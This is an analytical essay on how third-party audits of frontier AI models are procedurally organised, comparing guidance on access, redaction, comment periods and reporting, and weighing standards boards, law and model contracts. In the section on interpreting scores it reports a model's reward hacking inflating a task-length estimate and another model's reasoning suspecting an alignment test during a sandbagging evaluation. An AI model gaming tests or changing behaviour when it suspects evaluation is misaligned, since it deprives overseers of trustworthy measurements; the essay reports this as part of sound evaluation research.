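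A description of this sort can still become a rule. A month after publishing the report, the Frontier Model Forum commented on an official testing standard planned by NIST, the US government's standards institute. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix, and offered its own series of reports, including the one on third-party assessments, as a record of the relevant practices. If NIST agreed, developers' account of their current practices could shape official advice on what they ought to do.

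OpenAI, too, said it hoped to influence national and international standards when it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) on 29 May. The playbook is mostly about measurement. OpenAI wants each report to make clear whether the evaluator was trying to find the most a model can do, test its safeguards or compare it with other models. The evaluator's aim affects the choice of "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. An evaluator comparing two models may want to use the same harness for both, but that harness could make one of them look less capable than it is.

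Some of this advice is inconvenient for developers. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI thinks evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound, which reassures the public less than an upper bound would.

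Other advice suits OpenAI's interests. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its programming tool, and suggests an open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' models. An open-source harness has the advantage that evaluators can inspect it. But OpenAI also shows how much a harness can change a result, so its competitors might reasonably object to using one that OpenAI designed.

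### What governments wrote

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. In July 2026 it completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators. The members want businesses and governments to trust AI enough to adopt it, and they expect better measurement to help. They also have national interests. In February NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus among the members that reflected much of the American institute's own work, and promised that the institute would keep advocating for American interests in the network.

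The network's guidance covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, and mainly existing ones. It explains how to choose a test, adapt it, write the code and look for faults. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards or the interpretation of results. An evaluator in an embedded assessment would therefore find advice on running a benchmark, but not on interviewing engineers or requesting logs.

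Canada's institute covered reporting in a companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the ministry ISED. The piece recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to interpret the results, judge their quality and limits, and decide whether to deploy a system. Where feasible, the disclosures should also allow other evaluators to repeat the work.

### The ten questions compared

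The table compares the main guidance documents on the ten procedural questions that have to be answered in every audit. A dash means the document has no section or rule on the question. For AEF-1, it means Adan and colleagues mention none in their summary.

| Question | AI Evaluator Forum (AEF-1 and letter) | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who appoints and pays? | No payment that depends on findings, no ownership by a frontier developer | The developer engages the assessor. Funding needs more work | — | — |
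| 2. What is in scope? | The evaluator controls scope | Depends on the purpose of the assessment and the level of risk | Report which kind of claim the test supports | Define the purpose and what the test measures |
| 3. What access? | At least open-ended queries, ideally internals | The minimum information necessary. Training data and model weights stay protected | Advice on drawing out abilities, and reasoning traces where needed | — |
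| 4. How long? | Enough time, often at least 20 business days | Enough for a thorough review, with no figure | Report the time used, with no minimum | — |
| 5. How to record evidence? | Be open about methods | Document methods, results and limits | Check samples for known distortions every time | Record each change to a test, the reason and the effect |
| 6. When may the developer reply? | No timetable, but the evaluator keeps full editorial control | Repeated feedback during some reviews, with no limits on it | — | — |
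| 7. Who may redact? | — | Protect sensitive information, with no procedure | Details are subject to security and confidentiality | — |
| 8. What does the evaluator publish? | Methods, findings, access and terms | Comprehensive results, but rules for sharing them need more work | Six kinds of detail about the test | — |
| 9. Where do serious concerns go? | — | — | — | — |
| 10. How to settle disputes? | — | — | — | — |

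The documents overlap most on the second, fifth and eighth questions. An evaluator could follow nearly all of this advice by stating what a test was supposed to establish, recording how it worked and admitting its limits. But the documents agree less closely than a table suggests. In a statement on the network's early 2026 discussions, the UK AISI listed among the open questions what evaluators should share and how flexible their report template should be.

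Evaluators and developers contradict each other on access. AEF-1 starts from what evaluators need to reach a sound conclusion, while the Frontier Model Forum starts from the least a company can reveal. Both could call the result "appropriate access", so an agreement that used only that phrase would leave the disagreement unresolved until the evaluators arrived.

Guidance on replies and redactions is much scarcer, and the table contains none on serious concerns or disputes. Rules on these matters determine who prevails when the evaluator and the developer disagree, so one side has to give something up. Good measurement is burdensome too, but both sides can usually see some benefit in it.

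### What evaluators report

Guidance can spread much faster than practice changes. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) is the most direct study of how reports differ. It draws on a literature review, interviews with people who produce or use evaluations, and governance frameworks to identify six kinds of information a reader needs for context: who the evaluators are, what they examined, how they did it, what resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It then compares existing evaluation reports with this list.

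Reports varied widely, and most left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model. Staufer and colleagues also found that most regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on reporting. Their study came out before any of the guidance in the table, so it is a useful baseline but cannot show whether AEF-1 or OpenAI's advice has changed anything. Repeating the study with reports from 2026 would be a good test.

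In a November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues made a newer, narrower count, covering twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. For each project, they asked who held power over the evaluation, on what terms the evaluators got access to models and computing, whether the work was adequate for its purpose, and whether the evaluators could choose their targets, publish and continue without someone else's approval.

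Adan and colleagues split power into control over the design of a test and control over the computers, data, money and model access needed to run it. Projects in which Africans controlled only the design never reached more than partial independence. Only two projects, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African language project called SAfriSenti, rated "high", and in both the evaluators also controlled the resources. Adan and colleagues point out that part of this connection between resources and independence follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

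None of the eight projects suitable for comparison with AEF-1 documented all its minimum conditions for the African evaluators. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would, and that AEF-1 fits some of their cases imperfectly because it was designed with tests of developers' systems in mind. Missing documentation also doesn't prove that a condition was missing. Still, the result suggests that evaluators outside the small group with close links to developers would struggle to comply with AEF-1 even if they wanted to. Adan and colleagues warn that organisations with the resources to comply wrote most of the current minimum standards.

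### Running the same test

Members of the government network have tried to run tests together in exercises held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues categorised what each institute did and found that, in every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers.

In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people who labelled the answers. Kenya labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. The procedure was the same for every language largely because Singapore's institute carried most of it out. This is a sensible way to get comparable results, but it doesn't show that ten institutes working separately would follow the same procedure.

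Some of the testing was spread across more countries. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in the exercise on AI agents. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran models in any of the three exercises, although they may have agreed to specialise in other work. In the exercise on agents, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so applying the same scoring method to every language did not produce equally good measurements.

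Independent evaluators seem to share some habits when they interpret a score. In one example OpenAI gives, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

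Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a control condition. Apollo reported both results, giving readers a reason for caution that they could not have found in the score alone.

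METR and Apollo did this work before OpenAI issued its advice, so on this point the advice partly records what good evaluators were already doing. But OpenAI chose the examples, and they come from two of the most experienced organisations in the field, so we can't tell from them how often other evaluators make the same checks.

Contracts provide less evidence of a common practice. OpenAI offered evaluators different terms on redactions within a few months. After incidents in outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, it also said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and the reporting of incidents. This suggests that its procedures on these points were not fully settled.

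### What brings procedures together

The field is small enough for habits to spread through personal connections. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman also gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI, a philanthropic funder and a research centre at Georgetown University. Bak-Coleman adds that many members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given heavily to AI safety.

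Bak-Coleman presents these links as a threat to independence. They could also help explain any convergence in procedures, since someone who has worked with two evaluators can carry a good checklist or a bad assumption from one to the other. Agreement among organisations that share advisers and donors is therefore weaker evidence that a procedure is sound than agreement among unconnected organisations.

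Shared software also tends to make evaluators' procedures more alike. METR has moved its tests of how long a task a model can complete to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The international network also mentions Inspect as a source of ready-made tests. Evaluators who use the same framework tend to run tests and store results in similar ways, even if they haven't read each other's procedures.

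Developers encourage uniformity too, because several evaluators work with the same few companies. OpenAI sends evaluators its own advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and will publish open specifications. Appia could produce rules that both developers and evaluators accept if evaluators and other developers help write them, but evaluators may inherit another standard designed by the companies they examine if OpenAI and its peers do most of the work.

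### What keeps them apart

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to uniform procedures, since evaluators seldom see one another's terms. The September letter calls for evaluators to be open about these terms, which would help. The Frontier Model Forum also wants protocols for sharing findings without exposing commercial secrets, but lists them as work still to do.

Methods also change quickly. When NIST outlined its testing standard, it proposed a general framework instead of recommending specific methods, because the methods were changing too much. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more and more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. OpenAI's guidance doesn't cover how outsiders should test for misalignment, one of the main concerns of several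 evaluators now working inside AI companies.

Changing methods give evaluators more reason to disagree about tests than about procedure. A new kind of agent may need a new test harness, but it hardly affects whether a developer should have one week or two to comment on a draft.

There is also a shortage of skilled evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts understood both a field such as biology and how to draw out a model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred specialist staff is consistent with this. By November 2026, Transformer had published an article headlined *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

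Demand is likely to grow faster than the supply of experienced staff. If five developers each admitted three evaluation organisations, as the September letter might encourage, they would need 15 teams. The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, and not all of them specialise in this work. A large organisation could supply several teams but would probably have to hire people to staff them.

The shortage of experienced evaluators could make procedures more or less uniform. While the same few experts do most of the work, their habits will look like standard practice across the field. Once consultants and accountants fill the gaps, they will bring procedures from their own professions. Experienced evaluators are also the people best placed to write common rules, but doing so leaves them less time for audits.

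### Where agreement is visible

Evaluators, developers and governments agree most clearly that, when reporting on a test, evaluators should state its purpose, explain its method and acknowledge its limits. The better public reports do this, but it is unknown whether most reports now do.

There is also some agreement about how evaluators should be paid. AEF-1, the September letter and California's legislation all reject payment that depends on the result. But evaluators differ on whether to accept a fee at all, as METR's policy and Accenture's contract with Anthropic show.

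A common principle on redaction has begun to appear in contracts, although the published guidance contains little about it. Anthropic's terms with METR and OpenAI's terms with Apollo both prevent the company from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but two contracts are a small sample.

Developers and evaluators still differ widely on access and time. AEF-1's 20 business days is the only minimum in the table, and SecureBio had far less time with Astra. Developers routinely comment on drafts, but evaluators have no common deadline for comments or rule on which ones they may accept. Provisions for urgent warnings and disputes are even less developed. Charnock and colleagues have proposed a route for warnings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction at Anthropic, but evaluators working with other developers cannot assume they will have either option.

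## Can practice alone produce uniform procedures?

Labour arbitrators settled many procedural questions through practice, and evaluators will probably arrive at common timetables and report formats the same way. Access and redaction will be harder to standardise, because a rule that helps one side disadvantages the other, and because several conditions that helped arbitrators are missing from AI audits or favour the developer.

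### The conditions that helped arbitrators

Arbitrators could learn from published decisions, and evaluators now have some published reports to learn from. SecureBio, for instance, publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and issues corrections if it discovers an error or changes its mind. But these reports explain conclusions about a model and seldom explain how the two sides settled a procedural dispute. If a developer refuses to hand over some logs and the evaluator gives in, the next evaluator may find only a note that the logs were unavailable. An arbitrator's award might have recorded who wanted the logs, why the other side objected and who was right. Readers can also have trouble noticing what a report omits. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context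 without marking each omission.

AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, whereas the parties to an arbitration select arbitrators jointly. Evaluators therefore feel the same pressure as arbitrators to remain acceptable, but only to the company they are examining.

Audits also lack the two opposing parties found in arbitration. When an employer withholds a document in a dismissal case, the union complains and the arbitrator rules. The public is not a party to an audit contract and may never learn that there was something to object to. The evaluator can argue on the public's behalf, but it can only ask the developer to comply, whereas an arbitrator can order it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, observe that evaluators negotiating with developers find it difficult to insist on publishing their confidentiality agreements. They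 want regulators and the public, who don't depend on the companies, to press for openness instead.

The most important difference from arbitration is probably that the people harmed by a bad audit procedure may not know it. An unfair arbitration procedure harms a party to the case, who will object or refuse to hire that arbitrator again. But if evaluators get used to letting developers hold reports for two months, the harm falls on customers who would have stopped using a product in the first week and don't know they had reason to. The developers are content and the evaluators put up with the delay, so evaluators could converge on this practice without anyone complaining.

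The same few developers and evaluators work together repeatedly, which helps habits form. But the developer decides whether to work with an evaluator again. Charnock and colleagues quote the companies' safety frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A union that loses a case can still take the next one to arbitration under its contract, but an evaluator that annoys a developer has no right to conduct the next evaluation.

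The AI Evaluator Forum is the beginnings of a professional body for evaluators. SecureBio's published principles show how the Forum's standard, AEF-1, can spread. SecureBio explains how it meets each of the standard's conditions and adds other practices, such as keeping some test questions secret from everyone outside the organisation. It also promises a dated log of changes. If the Forum's other members did the same, anyone could compare their procedures clause by clause. However, the Forum represents only evaluators, whereas arbitrators wrote their codes together with organisations that appointed them.

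Finally, courts backed arbitrators by enforcing their awards, even when judges thought the awards mistaken. Courts have nothing comparable to enforce in an evaluator's report, which contains findings and recommendations but no orders. Manheim and colleagues think audits should work this way. A financial auditor who finds that a company owes more than it owns reports that fact, but the company has not "failed" the audit. Regulators and the public decide what to do about the finding.

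Because findings don't bind anyone, there is less pressure for consistency. Two packers who sleep on shift will compare their punishments, and one will protest if his is harsher, but two developers may never learn that one had a week to comment on a draft and the other a month. Evaluators can also disagree about a basic rule for years without anyone having to decide between them. Manheim and colleagues, for example, want evaluators to report a safety failure even if the developer fixes it before release, because a quiet fix hides that the company's own checks missed it. METR, by contrast, dropped a significant issue from the updated version of its review in May because it expected Anthropic to correct the error, although it also published the original.

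Sports tribunals and domain-name panels developed shared rules without meeting all these conditions, so evaluators may too. The greater danger is that evaluators will settle on rules that suit developers but that readers of their audits would have rejected.

### How a worse rule can last

Practice can settle on a poor rule even if nobody wants it. Suppose two evaluators, A and B, work with the same developers, and each must choose whether to give them 14 or 30 days to comment on a draft. Both gain by choosing the same period, because developers' lawyers then have only one timetable to learn and readers can tell when a report is late. Suppose also that 14 days is long enough to find the errors, so the extra 16 days only delay publication. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A and B, in that order, on an arbitrary scale.

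| | B allows 14 days | B allows 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A allows 14 days | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A allows 30 days | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both evaluators allow 30 days, each gets a payoff of 2. If both changed to 14 days, each would get 3, but an evaluator that changes alone drops to 1. Both allowing 30 days is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing alone. Both allowing 14 days is another, so either rule can last, even though both evaluators do worse under the 30-day rule.

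What A should do depends on what it expects of B. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will allow 14 days. A's expected payoffs are:

- from 14 days: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- from 30 days: 1q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

Choosing 14 days is better for A only if q, the probability it assigns to B choosing 14 days, is more than one-third. If B has allowed 30 days for years, A may reasonably put q at 10 per cent and stay with 30.

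Two evaluators could solve this with a phone call, but it is harder with twelve, the number of members in the AI Evaluator Forum. Suppose all twelve allow 30 days, and each one's payoff depends, by the same formulas, on the share of the other eleven that allow 14. Switching to 14 days raises an evaluator's payoff only once at least four of the others have switched. If four evaluators agree to go first, each has only three others allowing 14 days, so its payoff falls from 2 to about 1.5 until the rest follow. Any of the four could get about 1.7 by going back to 30 days, but the remaining three would then be too few to make switching worthwhile for anyone else.

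*Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner 1996) distinguishes two reasons why a contract term becomes more attractive as more companies use it. A company that copies a common term benefits from past use, because others have already found the drafting errors and courts may have ruled on what the words mean. It also benefits if others keep using the term, because lawyers and investors will still understand it years later. These benefits may lead companies to keep a term that is obsolete or was inferior from the start. Companies with unusual needs may also adopt a standard term when a different one would serve them better. An audit rule could be similarly unsuitable if evaluators applied the same comment period to a four-day test of one model and a three-month embedded assessment.

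The evidence comes from corporate bonds. In the late 1980s, many bond contracts included event risk covenants, which protect investors if an event such as a takeover suddenly makes the company a riskier borrower. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, studied how these covenants evolved. They found moderate to strong support for the idea that companies benefited from using the same terms as others and faced costs in switching. Underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, also significantly influenced the terms companies chose.

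The standard remedy in these covenants let investors sell their bonds back at face value. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* cites it as a term that persisted although it seemed inferior. Many government bonds also had a clause that required every bondholder to agree to certain changes, and it stayed in use for a long time although it was widely considered inefficient. The parties to these contracts had expert lawyers, so expertise alone does not prevent the problem.

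Kahan and Klausner suggest that a lawyer's reputation suffers less when a standard clause fails than when a clause he wrote himself fails, because many other lawyers chose the standard clause too. A lawyer advising a small evaluator might therefore copy METR's terms even if the evaluator's work is quite different. People also tend to prefer what they already have. Kahan and Klausner describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable but expensive power and the other with less reliable power at rates 30 per cent lower. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group chose the one they had, and only about 6 per cent chose the other group's.

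Kahan and Klausner do not claim to know how strong these influences are. Bond contracts are also far more numerous than audit agreements, so evaluators probably gain less from using identical terms than bond issuers do. A bad term should therefore be easier to replace now than it will be in a few years.

The game leaves out the public. Economists normally expect a contract to serve the people who sign it. Kahan and Klausner add that it also serves society only if it has no externalities, meaning effects on outsiders. Audits exist largely to benefit outsiders. If evaluators and developers all preferred 30 days, they would have no coordination problem. Readers would still wait an extra 16 days for every report, and better communication between evaluators wouldn't shorten the wait.

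### Let norms grow from practice

Even so, there is a good argument for waiting, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may fix methods in place before anyone knows whether they work. Some of the best evidence comes from Manheim and colleagues, who do not want to leave matters to practice. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a more powerful underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit standard written for the original version would soon have been inadequate. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT used language models that only produced text to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no internal audit had tested for. The same concern led NIST to leave specific test methods out of its proposed standard.

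Practice has also produced procedures that a committee might not have thought of. METR's decision to publish two versions of a review and its random check for missing transcripts both came from evaluators trying to solve immediate problems.

But immature methods are a reason to delay rules about testing, and most of the open procedural questions are about other things. Whether a company may delete an unfavourable finding, for example, does not depend on how the next generation of agents will work. Waiting will not keep such questions open, because developers and evaluators are signing contracts now, and each contract makes its terms look a little more normal. Those terms will tend to favour developers as long as developers control access.

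### An independent standards board

Manheim and colleagues think existing efforts to write standards are harmful as well as insufficient. Different bodies publish inconsistent standards, the standards go out of date, and nobody has the authority to say which ones no longer apply. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising its guidance, much as the American accounting standards board answers new questions when companies raise them.

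The board would combine principles with rules. For draft reports, the principle might be that developers get a fair chance to correct errors, and the rule might be that they have 14 days to do so. If an evaluator produced a 400-page report on several systems, the board could advise that 30 days was reasonable for reports of that kind, without rewriting the rule. Evaluators could also ask the board questions that their contracts did not answer. Developers, regulators, evaluators and people whom AI systems might harm would all take part, so the public would have a voice that it lacks in private negotiations.

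Keeping the board independent would be difficult. It would need developers' cooperation and technical knowledge, and many of the people who know enough to write good rules work for developers or may want to. Manheim and colleagues warn that the Frontier Model Forum could let the industry keep control of its own standards, and they admit that a board would not by itself prevent this. A board that only gives guidance also couldn't make developers follow it.

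Brundage and colleagues would give their "auditor of auditors" more power. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The risk of losing accreditation could stop evaluators from accepting bad terms, but it would not make developers offer better ones, especially while audits are voluntary.

### Minimum procedure in law

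A law can bind developers that don't want to cooperate, and legislators can represent people who are not part of the negotiations. Other industries rely on legally mandated inspection. Charnock and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses may slaughter animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present, and that the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Inspectors with a legal right of access have less reason to worry about whether a company will invite them back.

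The law could require developers to report their tests without specifying which tests to run. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that debates about AI concentrate on what the rules should be and neglect the institutions and processes that make and apply them. One of her examples is a national register of frontier models, which she proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much data and computing power they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about, but the models would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration.

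An audit law could follow the same approach. It might set a deadline for developers' comments, forbid the removal of findings for being unfavourable, and name an office to receive urgent warnings. These provisions would not become obsolete when a new kind of model appeared.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that traditional regulation can adapt quickly enough. He notes that many legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. This objection is strong against rules about technology, but weaker against procedural rules such as a comment deadline.

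A more serious problem with procedural law is that a legal minimum can become the norm. Manheim and colleagues describe a similar effect with maximum limits, where companies that find compliance expensive move as close to the limit as they can. If the law guaranteed 20 business days for testing, a developer that might have allowed 40 could offer exactly 20. American law might also make procedures less uniform. Hadfield reports that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025. If several states passed audit laws with different timetables, an evaluator might have to follow all of them in a single audit.

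### Competing private regulators

Hadfield's regulatory markets, the idea behind the proposals for licensed IVOs, are meant to attract private investment and new ideas to working out how to regulate AI. In Ball's version, developers choose whether to take part. If a private body finds that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer is protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. The government can authorise any number of these bodies, which compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

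This suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best procedure. One body might allow 14 days for comments and another 30, and after a few years the government could see whether the longer period made reports more accurate or only delayed them. A private body could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to do.

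But a developer that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but how well they worked would depend heavily on how closely the government supervised the private regulators. If the legal protection he proposes blocks a lawsuit over misuse, the victim loses the chance of compensation, and the public loses one of the few chances for a court to examine how an audit was done.

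Even if competition between licensed bodies worked well, it would encourage their procedures to differ, because each body would try to offer something its rivals did not. To make procedures uniform, the government would have to put common minimum rules in every licence. The uniformity would then come from the law, and the bodies would compete only on what those rules left open.

### Model agreements and published terms

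Some measures could start before anyone creates a board or passes a law. One is a model engagement agreement, a standard contract that the parties can adapt, like the templates Charnock and colleagues suggest. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every evaluator's contract had the same clauses on access and publication, a developer would gain less by switching evaluators.

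Mistakes in a template would also spread to the contracts that use it, so the drafters should decide at the outset when they will revise it. They could include separate versions for short tests and embedded assessments, so that evaluators don't have to choose between an unsuitable standard clause and writing their own. Underwriters had so much influence in the bond market partly because they saw many deals. The large developers and METR are in a similar position in AI audits, so a template that emerged without planning would probably look like the contracts they already use. Smaller evaluators and someone who speaks for readers should therefore be involved in the drafting from the start.

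Evaluators and developers could also publish their terms of access. Manheim and colleagues accept that evaluators need to sign confidentiality agreements but want the agreements to be public, so that readers know what an evaluator may be unable to tell them. SecureBio's principles already commit it to reporting which versions of a model it received, how long it had them and whether anyone paid for the work. A developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but not to hide poor results, and SecureBio tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

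Published terms would help new evaluators ask for what established ones had already obtained, but they could also lead developers to offer less. A company that allows 20 days and learns that its rivals allow 10 may decide it has been too generous. This is a reason to publish a recommended minimum with the terms, so that the lowest offer does not become the reference point. Details that would help an intruder, such as how visitors log in to internal systems, could stay in a private annex.

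### Default rules with stated reasons

A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For audits, the parties could depart from a default only if they published a specific reason. Two existing proposals take a similar approach. The Canadian guidance from ISED recommends that evaluators start from maximum transparency, and Charnock and colleagues propose a rule on refusing access requests.

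Suppose the default comment period is 14 days. A developer asks for 30 because the draft covers four systems run by different teams, the evaluator agrees, and this is disclosed in the published report. Everyone else still knows to expect 14 days, which solves the coordination problem in the game. If most embedded assessments turn out to need 30 days for the same reason, whoever maintains the rule has good evidence for changing it. Under a fixed rule, the parties would have put up with 14 days, and that evidence would have stayed hidden.

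Most parties will probably stay with the default, for the same reasons that companies keep standard bond terms, so whoever writes the defaults for audits will decide how most audits run. The requirement to give reasons could become a formality if developers wrote "for security reasons" every time. The rule could say that such a phrase doesn't count as a reason, so the default would still apply, but under a voluntary scheme only the evaluator could insist on this.

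Defaults suit rules that mainly affect the two parties, such as when meetings take place or how the developer submits its comments. They are less suitable for rules that protect readers, because an evaluator and a developer could agree, with reasons but without the readers' consent, that the developer may delete unfavourable findings. A few such rules would have to be compulsory. The AI Evaluator Forum could require its members to refuse contracts that break them, much as the organisations that run employment arbitrations refuse cases under the most unfair clauses. A developer could still hire an evaluator outside the Forum, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required the same rules.
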